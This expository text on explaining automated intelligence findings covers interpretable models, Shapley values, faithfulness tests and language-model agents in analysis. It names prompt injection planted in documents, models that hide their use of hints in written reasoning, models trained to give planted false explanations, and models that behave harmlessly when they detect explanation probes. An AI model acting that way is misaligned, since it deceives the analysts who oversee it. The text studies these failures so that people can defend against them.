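Software that finds a correlation does not identify its cause. In a guide for senior managers, CREST warns that people fill this gap with their own beliefs and hunches, and may read causes into a simple graph that the data don't support. An analyst who wants a substantive explanation has to propose a cause and then try to disprove it.

The physician John Snow had argued since 1849 that cholera spread through water. During an outbreak in London in 1854, he marked the cases on a map and saw that they clustered around certain wells. Leskovec and colleagues use this as an example of a pattern that led to a cause, and they claim that nobody would have found the cause without the clustering. This overstates the map's role, because Snow had already proposed the cause, and foul air, which most doctors blamed, could also have produced a cluster.

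The exceptions were better evidence than the cluster. A workhouse near the suspected pump had more than 500 inmates but only five deaths, and it had its own well. A woman who lived miles away in Hampstead died after drinking water brought to her from the pump. Contaminated water explained both cases. Foul air did not, because the inmates breathed the same air as their neighbours and the woman did not breathe the air near the pump.

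The analyst can treat the Orla Star in the same way. She first needs a mechanism, an account of how the suspected cause would produce the pattern. If the crew switched off the tanker's signal to take on sanctioned oil, the tanker had to reach a terminal and load, and a loaded ship sits lower in the water. She then lists rival explanations, such as a broken transmitter or someone jamming signals in the area. Each would leave different evidence. Her check on other ships' signals tests for jamming, and a broken transmitter might have left a repair bill. If a satellite image shows the tanker riding as high after the gap as before it, she should probably drop the idea that it took on a full cargo.

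A prediction is a fair test of an idea only if it concerns evidence that didn't suggest the idea. In the hotel example, the police could take their 250,000 pairs and check the next 1,000 days of records. The chance that a given pair shares a hotel again in that time by coincidence is about one in a million, so on average only 0.25 pairs would do so. Plotters who regularly met at hotels would probably turn up again, but so would married couples and flight crews. New data can therefore rule out coincidence without showing why two people meet.

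To find that out, the police need evidence that would look different depending on whether the innocent or the guilty explanation is true. In Zaidan's case, an analyst could have compared the dates of his trips with those of his broadcasts. If interviews with militants regularly aired soon after he came back, his job would explain the travel. He might still have carried a message for someone, but the travel would no longer be much reason to think so.

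## Methods for explaining why a system flagged something

An analyst who wants to test rival explanations for the Orla Star's behaviour has to decide which records to open first. If she knows the alert depended mostly on the eleven-hour gap in the tanker's signal, she can start there. An agency can tell her this by using a model she can read directly, or by applying a separate explanation method to a model too complex to read.

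### Models that people can read

A stored rule is the simplest readable model, and a scorecard is almost as simple. A scorecard might give a tanker 3 points for a signal gap of more than six hours, 2 for a position near a sanctioned port and 1 for a recent change of flag, and raise an alert at 5 points. A small decision tree reaches its result through a few yes-or-no questions. All three become unreadable if they grow too large.

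A generalised additive model is more flexible. It uses a separate curve to assign points for each feature, then adds up the points. The points for a signal gap, for example, might rise steeply up to six hours and then level off. The analyst can use the curve to see how many points an eleven-hour gap adds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes linear models and scorecards as special cases of generalised additive models.

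Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, though many engineers believe they are, at least when the data has meaningful features such as age or number of arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. A list of three rules that used only age and number of past crimes was just as accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

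Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven datasets by F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and the best opaque model 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36 and the best opaque model 0.97, but a decision tree scored 0.93. The new type of readable neural network that the paper proposes came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and was 0.06 behind on the seventh.

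An agency can't easily predict which readable model will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of them classification tasks. No method was consistently best at classification, and dataset properties such as size didn't reliably predict which method would do best. They didn't test opaque models, so their results don't settle the dispute with Rudin. But an agency can't conclude that it needs an opaque model just because one readable model was inaccurate.

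The performance gap between opaque and readable models tends to be larger for subtle patterns in data with very many inputs, according to *Transparent AI* (2025). Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, so using an opaque model to find tankers in satellite images is reasonable. For a score based on a dozen named features, the supplier of an opaque model should have to show that readable models did worse.

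### Dividing a score among its features

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This is easy if the output is a weighted sum. For example, a program might compare each tanker with the average tanker on three features, multiply each difference by a weight, and add the results.

| Feature | Weight | Orla Star compared with the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of signal gap | 2 | 1.5 above | +3 |
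| Time near sanctioned ports | 1 | 0.5 above | +0.5 |
| Age of ship | 0.5 | 1 below | −0.5 |

The Orla Star scores 3 points more than the average tanker. The signal gap accounts for all of the difference, because the other two contributions cancel out. The analyst now knows to check the gap first, but not whether it really happened or what caused it. A broken coastal receiver would produce the same 3 points as a captain who switched off the transmitter.

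The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If every tanker in the same waters had an equally long gap that night, the gap would contribute 0 in a comparison with those tankers. Both results are correct, but the comparison with nearby tankers would have led the analyst to suspect jamming.

Most opaque models don't simply add up their inputs. A signal gap near a sanctioned port might raise the score far more than the gap and the port would separately. Shapley values offer a way to divide the score in such cases. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. To calculate a feature's value, a program adds the features one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the output changes when it adds that feature, and averages the changes:

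φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those features are known. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

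Suppose the average score is 10. The expected score is 20 if only the gap is known, 10 if only the port is known, and 60 if both are known. The gap adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30. The port adds 0 or 40, so its value is 20. Together they account for the 50 points above the average score. An analyst who reads "port: 20" might conclude that the port was suspicious in itself, although it adds nothing without the gap.

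With 80 features, as in SKYNET, there are about 10²⁴ possible sets of features, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. They also have to fill in the features that they treat as unknown, often with data from other cases. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a ship that is moored and travelling at 15 knots. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores ships that can't exist.

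LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and they depend on how much LIME alters the copies. Suppose a score jumps once a gap exceeds six hours and doesn't rise after that, and the flagged case has an eleven-hour gap. If LIME varies the gap by up to two hours, the gap will seem irrelevant, but if it varies the gap by up to eight hours, the gap will seem important.

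CREST advises system developers that showing only a few features can help, because people can keep only about five to nine in mind. But it warns that people can come up with a story to fit almost any combination of features, especially a story they already believed.

### What would have changed the result, and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result. For example, the logistic regression gave the Orla Star 87 out of 100. With an alert threshold of 80, the platform would not have flagged the tanker if the gap had lasted nine hours instead of eleven, or if the ship hadn't changed its flag in the past year. Either change would have lowered the score to 79.

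This can reveal a weakness that a list of contributions does not show. The change of flag added the fewest points, so the analyst might not have checked it. But if the matching software mistakenly took it from another ship's record, correcting the error removes the alert.

A flag usually has several counterfactual explanations, and software that shows only one can mislead. Some are useless, such as "if the ship were ten years younger". CREST recommends letting analysts ask their own what-if questions, as a loan applicant might ask what would happen if their outgoings fell by a certain amount. The answers describe the model's behaviour and don't show what the crew would have done in other circumstances.

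Software can also retrieve past cases that resemble the new one, along with what investigators found. If three of the five most similar tankers had carried sanctioned oil and the other two had faulty transmitters, the analyst has two hypotheses to test. The case files describe real events, so they can help her find a substantive explanation.

Similar past cases explain some models' results more faithfully than others'. The k-nearest-neighbours method labels a new case according to the most similar past cases, so those cases determine the result. With other models, someone has to choose a separate measure of similarity, and the cases shown may have had no influence on the score. An agency with records of only 40 confirmed smugglers may also have no good match for a new case, but the software will still return the five closest.

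### Saliency maps for images

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. Such a map could have revealed that one program was distinguishing huskies from wolves by their backgrounds, because the colour would have covered the snow or furniture instead of the animal.

A saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network used them. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph. An analyst who saw only the husky map, with the dog's face in bright colours, would probably trust the label. She can guard against this mistake by asking for the map of a rival label. If the maps for "missile launcher" and "fuel truck" look the same, neither helps her decide which vehicle is in the image.

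### Explaining a finding that comes from a network

A graph neural network scores people or ships by combining information about each one with information about its contacts. It repeats this step, so after two rounds a person's score depends on their contacts and their contacts' contacts, who could number 2,500. A graph explainer tries to pick out the few links that most affected the score.

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an early method for explaining predictions made from network data. The method gives each link an adjustable weight and searches for a small set of links that preserves the original prediction. SubgraphX searches for an important connected piece of the network and rates the candidates with a method based on Shapley values. Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change to the network that would reverse the prediction.

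A graph explanation might show a chain from Anton to a mechanic to a dock foreman. The analyst can open the records behind both links and may discover that the mechanic is two people with the same name. This makes graph explanations attractive for intelligence work, provided that the links they highlight determined the score.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Researchers often test graph explainers by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, as Teofili and colleagues did with language models. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues did this in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) for eight explainers on ten graph tasks, with about two million explanations. They removed links in the order each explainer gave and compared the effect with removing them in random order. A score of 1 means the explainer's order always weakened the prediction faster than a random order, and 0.5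 is roughly what a random order would score. The table shows four of the explainers.

| Method | Score when classifying entities | Score when classifying links | Average removals needed to change an entity's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 37 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 43 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.31 | 61 |

The two gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. They did much better than GNNExplainer and GraphMask, even though only the latter two were designed for networks. Nerini and colleagues counted ties as failures, so the scores below 0.5 don't prove that GraphMask was worse than guessing. The last column shows that even the best method had to remove 37 links on average to change the result, so an analyst who sees only the top three may miss most of what the prediction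 depended on.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that the test is less objective than it looks. Suppose a model averages information from Anton's three contacts, so each counts for a third. If a tester deletes two contacts, the remaining one counts for the whole average, but if the tester keeps all three and sets the information from two of them to zero, the remaining one still counts for a third.

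Di Mauro and colleagues ranked links using each definition of removal, then tested both rankings under both definitions. The choice of test affected the comparison in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model. In nine, each ranking did better in the test that matched its definition. A supplier could therefore make its explainer look more faithful by choosing a test that favours it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, had already found that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

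Some graph models produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. One component selects a small part of the graph, and another bases the prediction on that part alone. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because the selection can serve as a code. Suppose every file contains a bank and a phone company. The first component could select the bank if a man belongs to a particular religion and the phone company if he does not. The second could then flag him whenever it receives the bank. The analyst would see the bank as the explanation, with no sign that religion played a part.

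Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, trained three self-explaining models on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations chosen in advance. The models' explanations closely matched the chosen ones in 11 of 12 cases, and their accuracy mostly stayed about the same. One common test of faithfulness rejected only 4% to 5% of the false explanations on a dataset of molecules. Another rejected 99% on the molecules but at most 3% on an artificial dataset. The researchers' new test rejected 48% to 100%, depending on the dataset and model. Such explanations can also arise without anyone planting them, so a model's ability to explain itself is not evidence that its explanations are true.

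### Unstable and conflicting explanations

A useful explanation shouldn't change much when the input barely changes. If the gap in the Orla Star's signal were six minutes shorter and the score stayed at 87, the main reason for the alert should stay the same. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies showing that LIME and SHAP can fail this test and that their explanations can be manipulated. For example, a dishonest supplier could build a model that recognises the artificial copies LIME creates and behaves harmlessly on them.

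The recent graph studies tested whether an explainer produces the same explanation when rerun on the same input, which is easier to measure. Nerini and colleagues found that gradient methods were perfectly repeatable and that GNNExplainer's ratings of links scored 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1. But Di Mauro and colleagues report that reruns of GNNExplainer often produced weakly correlated rankings.

The two findings may be compatible, because Nerini and colleagues compared the ratings, not their order. If one run rates three links 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 and the next rates them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, their measure gives a stability of 0.97, even though the most important link has become the least important. That change would matter to an analyst who reads from the top of the list.

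Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often met this problem. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either described an arbitrary way of choosing between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to having no way to choose.

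Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, the change of flag contributed least to the Orla Star's score, yet the alert would have disappeared without it. Agencies should therefore choose an explanation method for a stated purpose and test it before analysts use it. If analysts can choose among several methods after seeing the results, they may pick the explanation that fits what they already think.

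### The CREST guidelines

A faithful explanation may still not be useful to the person who receives it. Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021), in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, propose five guidelines for CREST, which receives part of its funding from the British intelligence agencies. They derive the guidelines from a general account of how explanation works:

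1. An explanation should include relevant causes. These should be plausible and either directly affect the event or account for most of it. If a person brought the event about, the explanation should treat it as a deliberate act.
2. It should include the features that matter to the situation and to the goals of both parties.
3. It should fit the audience's knowledge and aims.
4. It should be interactive, so that the person receiving it takes part.
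5. Where necessary, it should help the person act or do better in future.

No single method meets all five.

| Guideline | Methods that help to meet it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant causes | Past cases, if the files record causes | The cause of the new case |
| Relevant features | Readable models, Shapley values, LIME, saliency maps, graph explainers | Features that matter to the commander but not to the model |
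| Fit to the audience | Short scorecards, counterfactuals and past cases, which need little statistics | Knowledge of what this particular reader wants to find out |
| Interaction | Readable models and what-if tools | A way to question a fixed list or image |
| Use for action | Attributions and counterfactuals, for choosing which records to check | Grounds for acting against a person or ship |

The first guideline is the hardest for software to meet because it requires a substantive explanation, whereas a Shapley value is part of a model explanation. Baber adds in *Why Are You Telling Me That?* that people need to know why a decision was reached and what it means for their beliefs and actions, as well as how the algorithm works.

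### Explanations in secret work

An explanation can expose a secret source. If an alert about Anton lists "phone near the quay at 21:40" as its main reason, anyone who reads it learns that the agency can locate his phone. Hiding that line may not be enough. In the attribution example above, if the screen shows the total of 3 points and the contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 but leaves out the signal gap, the reader can work out that a hidden feature contributed 3 points and that the alert depends on it. The agency could instead combine features into broad groups, such as "movement" and "ownership", but this would make it harder for the analyst to find the record to check.

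The problem is worse when allies share findings. Preece and Cerutti argue that explanations matter especially in coalitions, where commanders may have no technical training and may rely on a partner's unfamiliar sensors. The partner is also most likely to hide the source from these commanders. As a possible compromise, a cleared analyst on the partner's side could check the full explanation and tell the commander how reliable they judge the finding to be, though the commander would then have to trust the analyst instead of the software.

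An opponent can also use an explanation to learn how to avoid detection. "It would not have been flagged if the gap had lasted nine hours" helps a smuggler as much as an analyst. A captain can easily turn the transmitter back on sooner, but he can't easily hide how low a fully loaded ship sits in the water. Leaked explanations are therefore less useful to smugglers when the model relies on features that are hard to change, such as the ship's draught.

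Agencies should also ask whether withholding an explanation protects an informant or a company's secrets. Rudin notes that companies have a commercial reason to keep models opaque, since customers might not pay for a model made of three simple rules. Protecting a company's sales is a weaker reason to withhold an explanation than protecting an informant, and it shouldn't stop a cleared inspector from seeing how a score works.

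An agency can sometimes reveal the fact behind an alert without revealing the model. Commercial services also record ships' position signals, so officials could ask the Orla Star's owner why the signal stopped that night without exposing a secret source, the model's weights or the alert threshold. A smuggler would learn only that someone had noticed the gap, and an honest owner could explain it by producing, for example, a repair bill.

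## Language models that search the data and draft reports

Instead of reading alerts, an analyst can type a question about the Orla Star in ordinary English. A language model connected to the platform searches the records and writes an answer, usually with reasons and references. Whether the answer gives the substantive explanation that a score lacks, or only appears to, depends on what the model looked up, what it left out and whether the references support the text.

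### From a question to a written answer

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, based on the text so far. By itself, it has no access to current records such as this week's port register. Engineers therefore give it tools, which are programs it can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The platform runs the request and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

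Suppose the analyst asks, "Was Anton Chaykin in contact with any tankers in early April?" An error can enter at each of six steps.

1. The model interprets the question. It has to decide whether a call to a shipping agent counts as contact and when "early April" ends. It may choose without telling her.
2. It writes a query for Anton's phones, the calls they made from 1 to 7 April, and the ships linked to the numbers called. If it filters every record by date of entry, it loses the officer's report of 9 April, which is the only record that connects Anton to phone 4417.
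3. The platform runs the query on the connected sources that the analyst is allowed to see. If it returns at most 50 rows and there are 80, the model may write about the 50 as if they were all of them.
4. The model reads the results. For long documents, a search program usually picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question. A sentence about Anton selling his phone in March doesn't resemble a question about tankers, so the program may skip it. An opponent can also plant instructions to AI systems in a document, and the model may follow them.
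5. It writes the answer: "Anton called the Orla Star on 3 April." The records show only that his supposed phone called a number on the ship's port form.
6. It adds a reference to the phone company's file. The file does contain a five-minute call, but it doesn't show who was speaking.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of the first error. An online seller wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. The right answer is two, but the AI assistant answers five because it counts units instead of products. The seller reads its explanation, skims its code and accepts the answer. Gu and colleagues expect such errors to persist however good the models become, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

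In one study, 22 professional data analysts checked AI-written analyses. They often began by asking what the AI had done, and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. This order is sensible, but an analyst who finds nothing odd in the AI's procedure may never look closely at the data.

### Palantir's demonstrations

NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which summarises a March 2026 Wired report, describes software demonstrations in which Palantir shows how military analysts could use chatbots. The demonstrations use Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform with models such as Claude. In one, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images. The analyst asks which unit may be involved, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can then send a reconnaissance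 drone for more images.

The analyst can also ask the chatbot for courses of action. It offers several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which the analyst can send to a commander for approval. Once someone has chosen a plan, the software works out routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications. In a 2025 demonstration, Claude wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike.

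These are a supplier's demonstrations, so they don't show how well the chatbot performs in the field or how often it names the wrong unit. A Russian tank company has about ten tanks and a battalion has 30 or 40, so an image of ten tanks could show a whole company or part of a battalion. "It could be a battalion" is a reasonable answer. But if the chatbot then drafts attack options from the same conversation, each plan depends on that guess, and a commander who sees only the plans may not know that the unit's identity was a guess.

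The model behind the chat window can also change. Mathews (2026) describes Palantir as the main channel through which the Defense Department has used Anthropic's Claude. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that US forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran. But Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic's products a "supply-chain risk", and the company sued. If an agency replaces one model with another, its test results for the old model don't apply to the new one, although the analyst's screen may look the same.

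### Reports written without human hands

Some intelligence agencies already circulate machine-made products. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US imagery agency NGA, said his agency had adopted a standard label for them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label shows which steps a machine carried out, such as analysing the image or sending out the product. Software also fills in the label. The NGA declined to publish the template or its full text.

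Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. From his description, the label would show a commander that nobody had checked an image, but not how often unchecked images are wrong. He also said a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Those areas make up most of the NGA's important work, so it is unclear which products he thought could safely go out unchecked.

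The labels could also matter for training later models. In May 2025 the NGA was starting to train commercial models on its own past reports (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). A year later Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who runs the agency's operations, said that it structures analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems (Dille, MeriTalk). If unlabelled machine-written reports enter this material, a new model may learn an old model's mistake as though an analyst had confirmed it, which would be circular reporting in the training data. Engineers can filter out machine-written reports only if the labels stay attached.

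Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the NGA would publish a framework for its use of AI "very soon". In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she assigns volume, speed and pattern recognition to machines and leaves people to decide what a pattern means. The framework was still forthcoming in mid-June.

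In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that this may be the first such report with no human involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the NGA's announcement ten months earlier, unless written reports and annotated images are counted separately. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) does not mention the report's subject or any check of its accuracy.

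Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, so an analyst who begins with a draft of them begins with conclusions the software has generated. And if the same model drafts and checks a report, it may miss its own mistakes. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

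On 30 June, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) similarly said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and that only people can decide which path to follow. But to correct course, the agency has to find out which reports were wrong, which isn't always possible in intelligence.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

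If the analyst asks the chatbot why it suggested an armoured battalion, it will produce a reason the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. This process does not ensure that the reason matches the calculation that led to the suggestion.

Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its actual computation in a simple case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. The answer was right and the method it described was valid, but the model hadn't used that method.

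Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but those steps can leave out information that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. Some hints were the user's own opinion, and others were hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so analysts shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

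A user's opinion is probably the most common hint a model receives on an intelligence platform. An analyst who asks, "Is this the armoured battalion we were expecting?" has suggested an answer. The model may agree because of her wording but cite the number of tanks as its reason. She can test for this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning a battalion.

Reasoning models seem to be an improvement. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans used a somewhat different set of hints and found that R1 described the hints' influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that tests with simple hints make written reasoning look worse than it is. When METR used hints so complicated that the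 models had to work through them step by step, the written reasoning almost always showed them doing so.

An analyst can therefore rely more on a long calculation of dates and distances, which the model probably needed to reach its answer, than on a short reason for a judgement it could have made in one step. The figures come from exam questions and from models more than a year old, so they may not hold for the models agencies use today. But Teofili and colleagues' 2026 tests of record matching showed that newer models have the same problem to some extent.

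### Whether the references support the text

An analyst can check a model's references more easily than its reasons because she can open the references, and published tests suggest that she should. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of seven models on 800 medical questions, which compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

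The errors seem to cluster, judging by the last two figures. If 30% of statements were unsupported at random and each answer had five statements, only about one answer in six would be fully supported (0.7⁵ = 0.17), but slightly more than half were. An analyst who finds one bad reference in a draft should therefore check all the others.

Chatbots have trouble citing sources for news as well as medicine. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four chatbots. They found that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.

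An intelligence platform can prevent some of these errors, such as invented references, by automatically rejecting any reference to a record that the query didn't return. It is harder for the platform to check whether the record supports the sentence that cites it. In the answer about Anton, the reference leads to a real file about a real call, but the file doesn't fully support the sentence.

A model can also cite a record that supports a sentence it would have written without that record. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-rationalisation. The model writes something it learned in training and then attaches a document that supports it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. This matters if the record turns out to be false, because the analyst may wrongly assume that the model's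 conclusion depended on it. To find out whether it did, she has to remove the record and ask the model again.

### What the analyst can and cannot check

A platform can make much of this process visible if it saves each query, its results and the version of the model.

| Part of the process | What the analyst can check | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Its dates, spellings, filters and row limit | Why the model read her question this way |
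| The records returned | The full list, including records that the answer doesn't cite | Records that a different query would have found |
| The cited passage | Whether it supports the sentence | Whether the model relied on it |
| The selection | Which returned records the answer leaves out | Why the model left them out |
| The stated reason | Whether the answer changes when she changes the facts it mentions | The calculation that produced the answer |

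An analyst needs some skill to use these checks. A query in code is little help if she can't read code. If the model that wrote the query also translates it into plain English, the translation may describe what she meant to ask instead of what the query does. It is safer to use a conventional program that translates the query's filters by fixed rules. When she reruns a query, she should run each version several times, because models usually choose their words partly at random and one different answer may be chance.

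### Wider searches and hidden omissions

A language model could help most by finding evidence against a hypothesis, which analysts under time pressure may not look for. Suppose the analyst suspects that the Orla Star took on sanctioned oil. She can tell the model to assume that she is wrong and to search for repair bills, reports of signal jamming and sightings of the ship elsewhere. It can try every spelling of Anton's surname and search documents in languages she doesn't read. Working alone, she might open twenty records in an hour. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that American intelligence could become obsolete if it doesn't change how it works.

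But prose can conceal what is missing. Readers can see an empty cell in a table, but they may not notice when a paragraph leaves out a repair bill. "No contrary evidence was found" may mean that the model searched well or that it used the wrong dates. Martin's *ai and expertise*, another essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. An analyst who lets a model search and summarise delegates part of that work again, but she remains answerable for the result, including records she never saw.

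An agency could estimate how much its model misses by comparing it with a separate human search. Suppose the model finds 40 relevant records on the Orla Star. An analyst who hasn't seen its results finds 20, of which the model had found 16, or 80%. If the model found 80% of all relevant records, there are about 50 in total. The two searches found 44 different records, so about six are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the records that are easy to find.

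The agency should do this calculation separately for evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose 15 of the colleague's 20 records support the idea that the tanker took on sanctioned oil, and the model found 14 of them. The other five contradict it, and the model found two. The model still found 80% of the records overall, but it missed three of the five that could have cleared the ship.

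## What analysts do with automated findings

Analysts may not use the source records, model explanations and saved queries that their agency gives them. An analyst may accept a wrong alert without opening the records, or dismiss a correct one because it came from a machine. Psychologists call the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. Most experiments on these tendencies used students, online workers or doctors. A few researchers have observed or interviewed small numbers of professional intelligence or crime analysts.

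### From a cue to a claim

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, report interviews with six experienced analysts from British defence intelligence. Their subjects included cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each analyst described a memorable task from start to end. The tasks followed a similar path, although analysts often returned to an earlier step:

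1. A cue prompts the analyst to start work. It may be a customer's question or a change she notices, such as a tanker off its usual route.
2. She works out what the customer already knows, what they need to know and how soon.
3. Some facts are missing, so she uses intuition to form a provisional story and plans where to search.
4. She follows lines of inquiry that could support the story or change it.
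5. She challenges the resulting hypothesis. Four of the six analysts described testing their ideas on colleagues.
6. She writes her claim, with caveats and a trail back to the source reports.

An alert about the Orla Star enters this path at the first step, as a cue. A drafted key judgement looks like the result of the sixth step, so an analyst who receives one has to deliberately go back through the earlier steps. The interviews don't show how often analysts do that. People also tend to remember their more interesting tasks, which probably received more care than one of many alerts on a busy day.

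### Crime analysts and a ranked list

The closest observation of analysts using an automated finding comes from the police. A section of Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) looks for sexual offences against strangers that the same person may have committed. Its database holds about 37,000 cases. An analyst starts with one of them, the index offence, and a tool called LATIS ranks the others by the probability that they are linked to it. Beside each probability, the tool shows five features: how similar the offender's behaviour was, how far apart the offences were in distance and time, and how much the time of day and the victim's age differed. A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score.

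*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 observed sessions in which six analysts used LATIS on three real crime series. Each list contained 20 crimes. At least one was linked to the index offence, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this.

Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked most at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the full file in another database, and next most at behaviour and distance. Partway down the list they stopped reading the probabilities, but they still looked at behaviour and distance for some lower-ranked crimes.

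The analysts could also open a behavioural matrix, a table of what the offender did in each crime. It resembles the tables they used to make by hand and doesn't depend on the AI's predictions. They opened it 279 times, 260 of those times to compare a single crime with the index offence. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the predictions as support and kept checking them with their usual methods.

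Use of the matrix varied widely between analysts. One analyst opened it 38 times in the first session. Another opened it four times in that session, for a total of 47 minutes, and only once in each of the next two, for 19 and 11 seconds. Woodhams and colleagues attribute a general fall in viewing time to simpler cases and growing familiarity with the tool. The second analyst may also have begun to trust the ranking, or have moved to other databases that the mouse tracker didn't cover. The time a window stays open is also a poor measure of reading. The first analyst's matrix was open for 129 minutes, longer than a typical session.

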